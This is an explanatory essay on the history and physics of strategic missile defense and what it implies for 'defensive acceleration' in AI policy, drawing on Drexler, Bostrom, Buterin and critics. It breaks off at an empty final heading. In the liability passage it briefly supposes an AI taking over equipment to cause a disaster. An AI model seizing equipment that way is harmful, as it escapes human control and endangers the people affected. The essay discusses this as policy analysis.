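# What the history of strategic missile defense implies for defensive acceleration in AI

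## How strategic missile defense works and what has been built

Strategic missile defense is the effort to stop long-range nuclear missiles aimed at a country's homeland. The United States has worked on it, with interruptions, since 1946, and the Soviet Union and later Russia have kept their own system around Moscow. Strategic missile defense is the longest and most expensive attempt to shield a whole country from a catastrophic weapon.

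That history now figures in a debate about artificial intelligence. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want to lower the risk of catastrophe by building protective technologies faster than harmful ones. Critics point to missile defense as a protective technology that they say provoked rivals and could not do all that was promised. How far this criticism applies to AI depends on why missile defense was hard, and much of the difficulty came from physics.

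Regional missile defense is easier than strategic missile defense. Systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot stop shorter-range missiles and rockets. Iron Dome's usual targets fly at about 1 kilometer per second and travel at most 70 kilometers. The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) travels at more than 7 kilometers per second and may cover 10,000 kilometers or more, most of it in space.

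### The flight of one missile

An ICBM is a rocket with a range above 5,500 kilometers. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. An ICBM fired from North Korea would reach Boston, about 11,000 kilometers away, in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which examines whether the United States could stop such an attack.

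An intercontinental ballistic missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, which is called the boost phase. The exhaust is so bright that infrared sensors on satellites can report the launch within about a minute. The missile is also most valuable as a target during this phase, because it still carries its full payload. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called this advantage "leverage" in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). The Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads, so destroying one missile during boost would have destroyed all ten, along with any decoys.

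The obstacle is time. An interceptor, the missile or other device sent to destroy the attacking one, must typically start within about 500 kilometers of the meeting point. It must fly at 5 kilometers per second or faster and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. If a human must approve the shot, the approval uses up part of that minute. The time available also depends on the attacking missile's fuel. North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, and its newer solid-fueled Hwasong-18 for only about 170.

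For many North Korean launch sites, the point where an interceptor would meet the missile lies over China, hundreds of kilometers inside the border. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any launch site, but each one spends most of its time elsewhere. The American Physical Society group therefore calculates that a defender would need many hundreds or even thousands to keep one always within reach of a single site.

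After the engines of a missile with several warheads stop, a small maneuvering vehicle called the bus usually aims and releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys. This can take up to six minutes, and the bus becomes a less valuable target with each release.

The warhead then enters the midcourse phase, coasting above the atmosphere for roughly 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for a defender to try more than one shot. But the warhead is only about a meter long, and the burnt-out final stage, scraps of insulation, other debris and any decoys travel with it. The defender has to work out which object in this "threat cloud" carries the bomb.

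Radar could easily tell a light decoy from a warhead in air, because drag would slow the decoy more. Air resistance slows an object at a rate of ρv²CA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, A its frontal area and m its mass. At the same speed, a balloon that weighs a hundredth as much as a warhead of the same size and shape therefore slows down a hundred times as quickly. In space, ρ is practically zero, and so is the drag on both. As the American public broadcaster PBS explains, a feather and a rock move at the same speed without air, so a light decoy released next to a warhead stays next to it for the whole midcourse phase.

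The terminal phase begins when the warhead and decoys reenter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and it lasts less than a minute. The air strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors have to be based close to the target to reach the warhead in time, so each site can protect little more than a city or a military base. A missile silo is built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, so its defenders can wait until the warhead is low and the air has stripped away the light decoys. Defenders of a city have to destroy the warhead much higher up, with less time to tell it from the decoys.

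### How an interceptor destroys a warhead

The first American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because their guidance was too crude for a direct hit. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, explained the method in a passage reproduced in *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Space has no air to carry a shock wave, but neutrons from a nuclear explosion penetrate a nearby warhead and heat its interior until it melts. The effect fades with distance, so one explosion could disable only a few warheads.

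The method had another drawback, which engineers call blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the surrounding gas, which then blocks radar waves. An attacker can exploit this. According to the American Physical Society group, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a disturbed region more than 400 kilometers across, and radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it.

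Better infrared sensors and faster computers later allowed interceptors to destroy a warhead by ramming it instead of using a nuclear charge, a technique known as hit-to-kill. The US Army first did this in space in June 1984, with a device that opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to make a hit more likely.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system that now protects the continental United States against ICBMs, also works by collision. Satellites and forward radars detect the launch. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the warhead and the objects travelling with it, and crews fire interceptors from silos in Alaska or California toward a predicted meeting point. Each interceptor releases a 1.4-meter-long "kill vehicle". If a radar suited to telling the objects apart is in the right place, it supplies data on which one is probably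 the warhead. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, but cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. An onboard computer selects a target by comparing the readings with stored information about how the warhead should look, and small thrusters push the vehicle into the target's path.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything an attacker adds to defeat a defense. The simplest example is a balloon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000) describes how an attacker could put the warhead inside a balloon of aluminum-coated plastic and release it among many similar empty ones. Making the warhead look like a cheap decoy, which specialists call anti-simulation, is easier than building a decoy that closely imitates a warhead. The defender must then shoot at every balloon or risk letting the warhead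 through.

The same group analyzed two other designs. A shroud cooled with liquid nitrogen would cut a warhead's infrared radiation by a factor of at least a million, so a heat-seeking kill vehicle would detect it too late to steer into it. An attacker with biological or chemical weapons could divide the agent among a hundred or more bomblets and release them just after the boost phase, creating far more targets than a small defense could intercept. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the American system then under consideration, concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build such devices.

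Not everyone accepts that last step. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes mixed results from the superpowers' work on decoys and other countermeasures. In 1961 Soviet engineers tested three countermeasures against their own experimental defense at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. According to Grigory Kisunko, who designed that defense, its operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the real target, a second device failed to open, and a change in radar tactics beat the third, a jammer. In U.S. tests, an early dispenser for chaff, clouds of small reflectors that clutter radar, did not fully hide the warhead.

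Kisunko had a stake in the outcome, and the institute that built the decoys recorded that a state commission thought highly of them after further flights. The results also date from the 1960s. Still, they show that a decoy that works in theory may need years of flight testing, which a poor country could find hard to afford or to conceal. Both sides agree on the physics of the vacuum, so the dispute is about engineering skill and confidence.

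By the later 1960s, U.S. Air Force engineers had largely lost interest in decoys and preferred to put several real warheads on each missile, each with its own target. This is called MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. Chaff and decoys took up weight and room, and a real warhead drew fire as well as a decoy did.

### Deterrence and stability

While engineers worked on stopping missiles, governments relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by leading the attacker to expect failure or unacceptable retaliation. A Soviet leader who expected to lose Moscow and Leningrad in return for New York had good reason not to fire. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, called deterrence the foundation of American security in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

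The threat of retaliation depends on the forces that survive to carry it out. McNamara wanted forces that could absorb a Soviet first strike and still do unacceptable damage in reply, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines are the standard example, because an enemy who destroys every airfield and silo in a country still faces the missiles on submarines it cannot find.

Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Two rivals would lack it if, for example, each had 100 missiles in silos at known locations and every missile carried ten accurate warheads. Either side could then aim a warhead at every one of the other's silos using just ten missiles, and keep 90 in reserve. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to fire first. If both moved their missiles to submarines, most of that reason would disappear.

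The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. GMD has 44 interceptors, and the American Physical Society group expects crews to fire four or five at each object that might be the warhead. At four per object, GMD can engage eleven objects. If the defender cannot tell them apart, a single missile that releases one warhead in a balloon and ten empty balloons would use up every interceptor, and an eleventh empty balloon would require four more. If the radars can reject the empty balloons, the defender needs only four or five interceptors for that missile. This is why so much of the argument about missile defense is about whether the defender can tell warheads from decoys.

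A calculation of this kind also describes only one moment, because each side can respond to the other. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* warns against the "fallacy of the last move", which is judging a new weapon or defense as though the competition would stop once it was introduced.

### From Nike Zeus to Golden Dome

The US Army began studying a defense against ballistic missiles under its Nike program in 1955, two years before the Soviet Union first launched an ICBM. In January 1958 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, gave the Army the lead on missile defense. Planners hoped the resulting system, Nike Zeus, would protect much of the United States from a Soviet attack.

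*National Missile Defense* (Kirby, 1999) describes how a Zeus battery used four radars. One detected the incoming missile at long range, a second determined whether it was a threat, a third tracked it, and a fourth guided the nuclear-armed interceptor. In 1962 a Zeus passed close enough to a test ICBM that, in its developers' judgment, a nuclear warhead would have destroyed the target. But the radars turned mechanically, and a battery could engage only one target at a time.

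The United States never deployed Zeus. Its successor, Nike-X, dates from 1963 and used radars that could form several beams at once. The first layer of Nike-X was a long-range interceptor, later named Spartan, that would strike outside the atmosphere. The second was the very fast Sprint, which would intercept whatever got past Spartan.

The Soviet Union meanwhile built its own anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to protect Moscow from American missiles, with nuclear-armed interceptors in a ring around the city. The Soviet government never extended the system to the rest of the country. Russia operates a modernized version today.

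Reports of Soviet deployments led Congress to press President Johnson for an American system. McNamara did not believe the United States could usefully defend itself against a full Soviet attack, so he settled on a smaller system, which he announced in September 1967. It used Nike-X technology and became known as Sentinel. Its main purpose, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1969* (1973), was to protect American cities against a possible Chinese missile attack in the 1970s. It would also have defended against an accidental Soviet launch, and the Army could have adapted it to protect American missile bases.

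Opponents of Sentinel included people who did not want nuclear interceptors near their homes. President Nixon suspended it in 1969 and announced a replacement, Safeguard, on March 14 of that year. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1971* (1973) gives three objectives for Safeguard: to protect America's land-based missiles from a Soviet strike, to protect the population from a Chinese one, and to guard against accidental launches. Safeguard used much the same hardware as Sentinel, but its main purpose became protecting the missiles America would need to retaliate.

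In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, reasoning that limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The treaty also banned mobile interceptors and any based at sea, in the air or in space, but allowed research to continue. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Safeguard began operating in 1975. Congress voted that year to shut it down, and by CSIS's count the site closed 315 days after it became operational.

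President Reagan reopened the question of missile defense in a television address on March 23, 1983. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) research program aimed to protect the population against a full Soviet attack and make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a broader goal than that of any earlier program. In their critical history *A Shield in Space?*, Lakoff and York (1989) stress that Reagan wanted to defend people and not just missile silos, and that he offered to share the results with Moscow.

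The program's first concrete plan, which the Pentagon approved in 1987, was less ambitious. It called for hundreds of satellites carrying interceptors and about 1,000 interceptors on the ground. Richard Cheney, defense secretary from 1989, described the goal as stopping 40 percent of the first wave of Soviet missiles and half of the SS-18s, enough to disrupt the timing of an attack on American forces. In 1991, as the Soviet Union weakened, President George H. W. Bush redirected the work toward defending against accidental launches and attacks by smaller powers, of up to about 200 warheads.

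The Clinton administration canceled the orbiting interceptors and at first focused mostly on regional defenses. North Korea's test of a three-stage rocket in 1998 increased political support for a national defense, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy one against a "limited" missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton's planners began with a design for 20 interceptors that would stop five simple missiles. Later stages would have raised this to 250 interceptors against as many as 20 missiles with more advanced countermeasures. CSIS finds that, over the decades, ambitions for missile defense have repeatedly started high and become more modest.

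The ABM Treaty did not allow a nationwide defense. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002, arguing that the country urgently needed protection against missiles that North Korea, Iran and Iraq might build. He ordered a first deployment by 2004, which became GMD. GMD now has 40 interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, and the Pentagon plans to add 21 of a new design from about 2028. The system is meant to stop a small attack, above all from North Korea. Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat in 2016, but the Pentagon's 2022 review of missile defense still relied on deterrence against Russian and Chinese ICBMs.

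President Trump set a much wider goal on January 27, 2025, with an executive order for an "Iron Dome for America", which the administration soon renamed Golden Dome. The order covers ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a group that again includes Russia and China. In May 2025, Trump announced that the system would include interceptors on land, at sea and in space (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*).

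The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, has since prioritized defense against a surprise strike on the country's leaders and an attack by a rogue state, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage of his plan, due by 2028, links existing equipment. The second, due by 2035, depends on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. In November 2026 the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money committed from the 2026 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

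## The case for building defensive technology first

The idea of defensive acceleration began to form during the debate over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1986, three years after Reagan's speech, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler expected these "assemblers" to make goods cheap and repair human cells. He also feared self-copying machines, which a hostile group could release to destroy the living world. He wanted a defense against them and explained how it would differ from the space weapons then under debate.

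### From active shields to differential technological development

Drexler called this defense an "active shield", in which tiny automated machines would hunt down dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He preferred it to a ban because he thought a ban would fail. Ordinary biochemistry leads to molecular machines, and ordinary computing leads to AI, through small steps that are each useful, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, because microscopic machines and software are much harder to find than reactors and missiles.

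Drexler expected the shield to come late, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a defense against it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore wanted the leading developers, who he hoped would be the democracies, to confine freely programmable assemblers to sealed laboratories, release to the public only versions limited to approved products, and keep the details of the first machines secret. This would give engineers time to test attacking and defending machines against each other inside the laboratories until they found a shield that reliably won.

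Drexler expected the shield to win because defenders fight on home ground, where they can prepare positions and stockpile resources. With these advantages, immune systems have survived a billion-year arms race. But his condition was that the shield, like the police, would face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. He thought the outcome of an open arms race between two powers with assemblers would be hard to predict, and he assumed that the leading power would prevent such a race. Missile defense has never met Drexler's condition, because the attacker is a government with its own factories and budget.

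Drexler also criticized the space-based missile defenses proposed in the 1980s. He wrote that almost any system that could destroy missiles in flight could also destroy a rival's defenses or keep the rival from putting any into space, so the rival would have reason to fear it. He sketched an alternative that would fire automatically, and only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side had launched them. No general would control it from day to day, and other countries could inspect its parts or help build it. It would obstruct both sides without threatening either, like a sea or a mountain range. Drexler did not know whether engineers could build this with existing technology, and he acknowledged that a ban on space weapons might be the best way to reduce the near-term risk.

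Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, wrote that molecular manufacturing did not need tiny self-replicating machines after all. By then the philosopher Nick Bostrom had turned the reasoning about shields into a general policy. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial value, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating machines could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

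Half of Bostrom's definition is about holding dangerous technology back. He even thought that, until defenses existed, force could be justified as a last resort against a state that refused to control assemblers. He also warned that even if a shield could stop a small group of terrorists, states with nanotechnology might still race to arm themselves, with stronger reasons to strike first than nuclear rivals have.

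Bostrom also wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive early because it could speed up work on other defenses. Two decades later, supporters of defensive technology had come to see AI as the main danger.

### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea its current name and much of its politics. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress, which the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement was also promoting. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared much of their enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called this view d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

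Buterin starts from the claim that technology will and should advance. Life expectancy rose so much in the twentieth century that even the world wars look like interruptions in the trend, and he concludes that a decade's delay would do great harm. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he added that a general slowdown would be unstable, because whoever cheated would get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, citing nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not expect it to work forever.

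Some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier. A world in which defense is easy is safer, and Buterin thinks it is also freer. He points to Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among powerful neighbors, and to the flat Eurasian steppes, where free societies fared badly. Technology can provide some of the protection that mountains do. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are hard to break into, and less reason to restrict people's movements if vaccines arrive quickly. Where defense is hard, people may turn to a strong protector who then stays in power. The geographic examples are only suggestive, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit.

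He concludes that people should build the protective technologies first, and that they will have to do so on purpose. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and investment. Profit alone would not have produced either result.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) observed that safety is a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and that Buterin had not explained how to make it profitable. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines, for instance, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's 2025 essay partly answers this with new ways to fund public goods. In one, human jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of others. This might direct money better, but someone still has to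 provide the money.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains, two of which concern the physical world. His category of physical defense includes military equipment and infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Biological defense covers protection against disease, from air filters to vaccines.

The other two domains concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against acts that almost everyone agrees are wrong, such as breaking into someone else's account. It includes secure chips, better cryptography and programs that use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. People agree less about what counts as misinformation, and Buterin calls protection in these disputed cases info defense. His favorite example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X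 that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Missile defense belongs to the physical domain, but Buterin does not make it a priority. He mentions "iron domes", including a system for Ukraine, but argues that resilient infrastructure is even more underrated. He wrote that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. Tools that let people live without distant suppliers could therefore save many lives and would be of little use to an attacker. He is wary of enthusiasm for military technology in general, because it seems to require believing that the strongest military power will usually be in the right.

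Buterin classifies nuclear weapons as "offense-favoring". In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he argued that a domain that favors offense need not be disastrous, because domains that favor defense can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but he was not sure that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This argument is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, because secure software and clean air do not protect a city from a warhead, and a large advantage for attackers in one domain may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

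It can also be hard to decide which technologies are defensive. Nielsen noted that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses. Buterin had anticipated this objection, writing that people also disagree about exactly which policies increase freedom but still find freedom a useful goal. That is a fair answer for air filters, which cannot hurt anyone, but it is less satisfactory for space-based interceptors, which Drexler complained could also shoot down satellites.

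### Why Buterin rejects central control

Many people who worry about AI want to put the most advanced systems under a single authority, such as a multinational consortium. Buterin objects that the authority may itself be the danger. He cites Covid-19 as one example, writing that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, though the origin of the virus remains in dispute. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air.

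AI would also make a bad government harder to resist. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and no ruler has been able to watch everyone. Robot armies and automated surveillance could remove both limits. Buterin therefore wants defenses that don't depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. He differs from Drexler and Bostrom mainly on this point. Drexler relied on the democracies to stay ahead of everyone else, and Bostrom was prepared to let powerful states enforce the rules.

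Buterin also cites nine polls he ran on social media. In each, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting one group monopolize it. Nielsen replied that Buterin's followers already tend to distrust central control. The polls are weak evidence about the wider public, but they led Buterin to ask whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

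### If AI arrives before the defenses

In *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay had come from people concerned with AI safety. They argued that building defenses would be a good plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them within another three. In that case the defenses would not be ready, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific way to do this, and he proposed two.

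One measure Buterin considers is liability, which would let people sue for the damage that AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with a system. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give laboratories and data centers a strong reason to secure their systems, which would speed up the building of defenses. Liability would do little about armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

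Buterin would support a "soft pause" if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received new digital signatures each week from all three of a group of international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the same signatures would work for every machine, the bodies could not shut down one country's computers and leave another's running, and they would find it hard to exempt an army.

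This is a large concession to central control, since any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI by refusing to sign. Buterin argues that the pause would apply to everyone equally, whereas export controls on AI hardware assume that one side is trustworthy and the other is not. Manufacturers would also have to install the chips well before anyone needed them, so the soft pause could arrive too late for the same reason as the defenses.

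Buterin described both measures as "temporary stopgaps" because he expects a laptop to match a supercomputer from five years earlier. They are useful only if people use the extra time to build defenses, and that time may be shorter than he hoped. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if progress continued it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpassed humans at essentially everything, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

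### Who has taken up the idea

Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found startups, opened a program for defensive technology in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First gained an option to invest $250,000 in the new company, and would then spend another 12 weeks helping it prepare to raise money. Entrepreneur First's co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led Britain's AI Safety Summit the year before, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". Startups can supply defenses that somebody will pay for, but this doesn't answer Nielsen's question about public goods.

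In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also supports defensive technology, including large investments in protection against biological attacks. But he combines it with restrictions, such as strict export controls on AI hardware and legal limits on surveillance with AI.

OpenAI has adopted both the idea and the name of defensive acceleration. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* dates the start of the company's Rosalind Biodefense program to May 2026. The announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, describes defensive acceleration as ensuring that advanced AI gives an advantage to "the people building society's defenses". OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, and offers it to selected agencies of the United States and its allies. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens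 orders for synthetic DNA.

OpenAI's version of defensive acceleration leaves out the decentralization that Buterin considers essential. Buterin wants to do without gatekeepers, but OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, and outsiders cannot inspect or copy its model as they could an open-source vaccine. The company has a practical reason for restricting access, since a model that helps scientists understand a dangerous virus might also help someone make one.

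### Three separate claims

People discussing defensive acceleration often conflate three claims: that defenses reduce harm, that they deter attackers, and that they can replace restraint on dangerous AI. Evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The claim that defenses reduce harm is the most modest. Buterin illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and 60 percent of people wear masks when a detector finds the virus and stay home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out even though the defense is far from perfect. The defense also works whether the virus came from a laboratory or a farm, because a virus cannot plan a way around it.

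Deterrence depends on what an attacker knows and wants. Someone who expects to fail may give up, but may also choose another target or prepare a larger attack. Accidents and natural outbreaks cannot be deterred. A government may also fear that a rival with a good defense is preparing to attack, a problem Drexler saw in the space weapons of the 1980s. A defense that would save lives in a war could therefore also make war more likely.

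The claim that defenses can replace restraint is the hardest to support. A defense that stops 90 percent of attacks reduces the harm by nine-tenths if the number of attacks stays the same, but if unrestricted AI makes attacks ten times as common, as many get through as before. If a single successful attack could destroy a civilization, stopping 90 percent is not enough even at the original rate. Nielsen raises a worse possibility, that there are undiscovered "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make, able to threaten civilization and impossible to govern once known. If they exist, he argues, the only sensible protection may be to avoid discovering them.

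Reagan made this kind of ambitious claim when he hoped missile defense would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The main advocates of defensive technology have been more careful. Drexler wanted to delay threats until shields were ready, Bostrom included delay in his definition of differential technological development, and Buterin added liability and the soft pause to his proposals once he took short timelines seriously. A company or government that cites defensive acceleration as a reason to leave dangerous AI unrestricted is claiming more for it than these advocates did.

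## Missile defense as a warning, and the case against reading it that way

Some critics of defensive acceleration point out that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative failed, and expect that defenders will also struggle against attackers who use AI. Others argue that missile defense can be dangerous whether or not it works. Supporters of missile defense dispute both points, and there are also reasons to doubt the comparison with AI.

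### SDI as a precedent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that AI often favors attackers. Their main examples come from biology and infrastructure. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus, which copies itself in the meantime. Power and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws, because operators cannot easily interrupt them for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders overlooked.

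They then cite SDI as a precedent, writing that despite heavy investment, an "impermeable defense proved unfeasible, and offense remained dominant." They conclude that governments should spread technologies that favor defenders but restrict those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe. For AI, this means tracking advanced chips, protecting the most capable models from theft and having companies block dangerous uses.

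SDI is weak evidence for a general rule. The program never deployed a defense, so nobody learned how well one would have worked. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, lists immature technology among the reasons the program ended, along with the collapse of the Soviet Union, the cost, and worries about treaties and stability. "Impermeable" is also a standard that few defenses meet. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that some software, such as the frequently updated Chrome browser, can do well without meeting it.

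*Superintelligence Strategy* also counts an AI-enabled missile shield, which would remove a rival's ability to strike back, as a possible "superweapon". It warns that merely pursuing one could tempt the rival to act before the shield was ready. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s for a similar reason. This danger is part of the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

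### The attack on "naive defensive acceleration"

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, makes a broader argument against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety from new technologies is mainly a matter of developing defensive ones faster. The essay interprets nearly fifty years of research into conventional and nuclear conflict as evidence against this belief. It argues that no technology favors defense in every setting, because the effect depends on geography, what each side wants and how the two sides respond to each other. It adds that anti-ballistic missiles can be "incredibly destabilising".

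Before the First World War, many leaders believed that new weapons gave a large advantage to whoever attacked first, and they planned accordingly. Historians call this the "cult of the offensive". The essay argues that there is a "cult of the defensive" today among people who worry about AI and biotechnology, with too much attention paid to inventing defenses and too little to the political institutions that build alliances and investigate and stop threats.

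This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects technology alone to solve the problem. It applies less well to Buterin, whose proposal the essay calls the most canonical form of defensive acceleration, because he added liability and a possible pause on computing power. The essay supports "careful defensive steering" as part of a larger effort.

The essay's main example involves two imaginary rivals, Nationplace and Countryland. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of it as Nationplace would spend to stop the invasion, an attack-to-defense cost ratio of 3:1. Countryland is flat and exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to prevent it, a ratio of 1:6.

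Either country could be the attacker, so neither ratio is enough to show what will happen. The essay multiplies them to get what it calls the compound offense-defense balance:

(3/1) × (1/6) = 1/2

By this method, a product below one means that both countries would rather attack than defend. Each dollar Nationplace spends on attack forces Countryland to spend six on defense, while each dollar it spends on defense forces Countryland to spend only three on attack. Nationplace has to spend about 33 cents on defense for each dollar Countryland spends on attack, but only about 17 cents on attack for each dollar Countryland spends on defense. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but it too gets twice as much from attacking as from defending.

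A modest improvement in defense may change very little. Countryland would have to cut the cost of defending itself by more than half before the product rose above one.

### What the multiplication assumes

The product shows how the two countries' costs compare. A government deciding whether to attack would also want to compare the cost of its own attack with the cost of its own defense, which can't be read from the ratios. Suppose defense costs Nationplace $1 billion and an attack costs it $2 billion. At the same ratios of 3:1 and 1:6, an attack costs Countryland $3 billion and defense costs it $12 billion. Nationplace can now defend itself for half the price of attacking. A product of 1:2 guarantees only that attack is cheaper than defense for at least one of the two countries. To conclude that both prefer attack, one has to assume that each cares mainly about how much it makes the other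 spend.

The method also treats attack as a substitute for defense. That makes sense when a successful invasion would remove the threat, but a nuclear attack on a country with missile submarines would not remove it. Suppose two such countries can each build a missile for a tenth of what it costs to stop one. Multiplying their ratios gives (1/10) × (1/10), or 1:100, so by this method both should have a strong incentive to attack, even though each would expect to lose its own cities in return.

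The essay takes the compound measure from *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), in which the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance by what an attacker needs to take territory. A nuclear attacker can destroy a country without taking any territory, so the cost of attack would have to include the damage from retaliation. Missile defense matters mainly because it might reduce that damage.

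The ratios may also shift from favoring attackers to favoring defenders as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, increases in spending favor attackers when spending is low but favor defenders once it is high enough.

Even so, defenses are not always safe to build. Later in the essay, Countryland walls off its borders and improves its ratio as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The product for the two rivals becomes 3:1, so both now have reason to defend. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons that it has never used against Countryland because it feared the disease would spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear, and the ratio between Stateground and Countryland falls to 1:50.

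The essay combines the two results with a geometric mean, √(3 × 1/50), which is about 1:4 in favor of attack. It acknowledges that nobody knows the right way to combine them. The average is less persuasive than the mechanism, which is that a barrier protecting one country can make an attack safer for another. With missile defense the effect would be more direct, because the shield could make an attack safer for the country that owns it.

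### Provocation, overclaiming and destabilization

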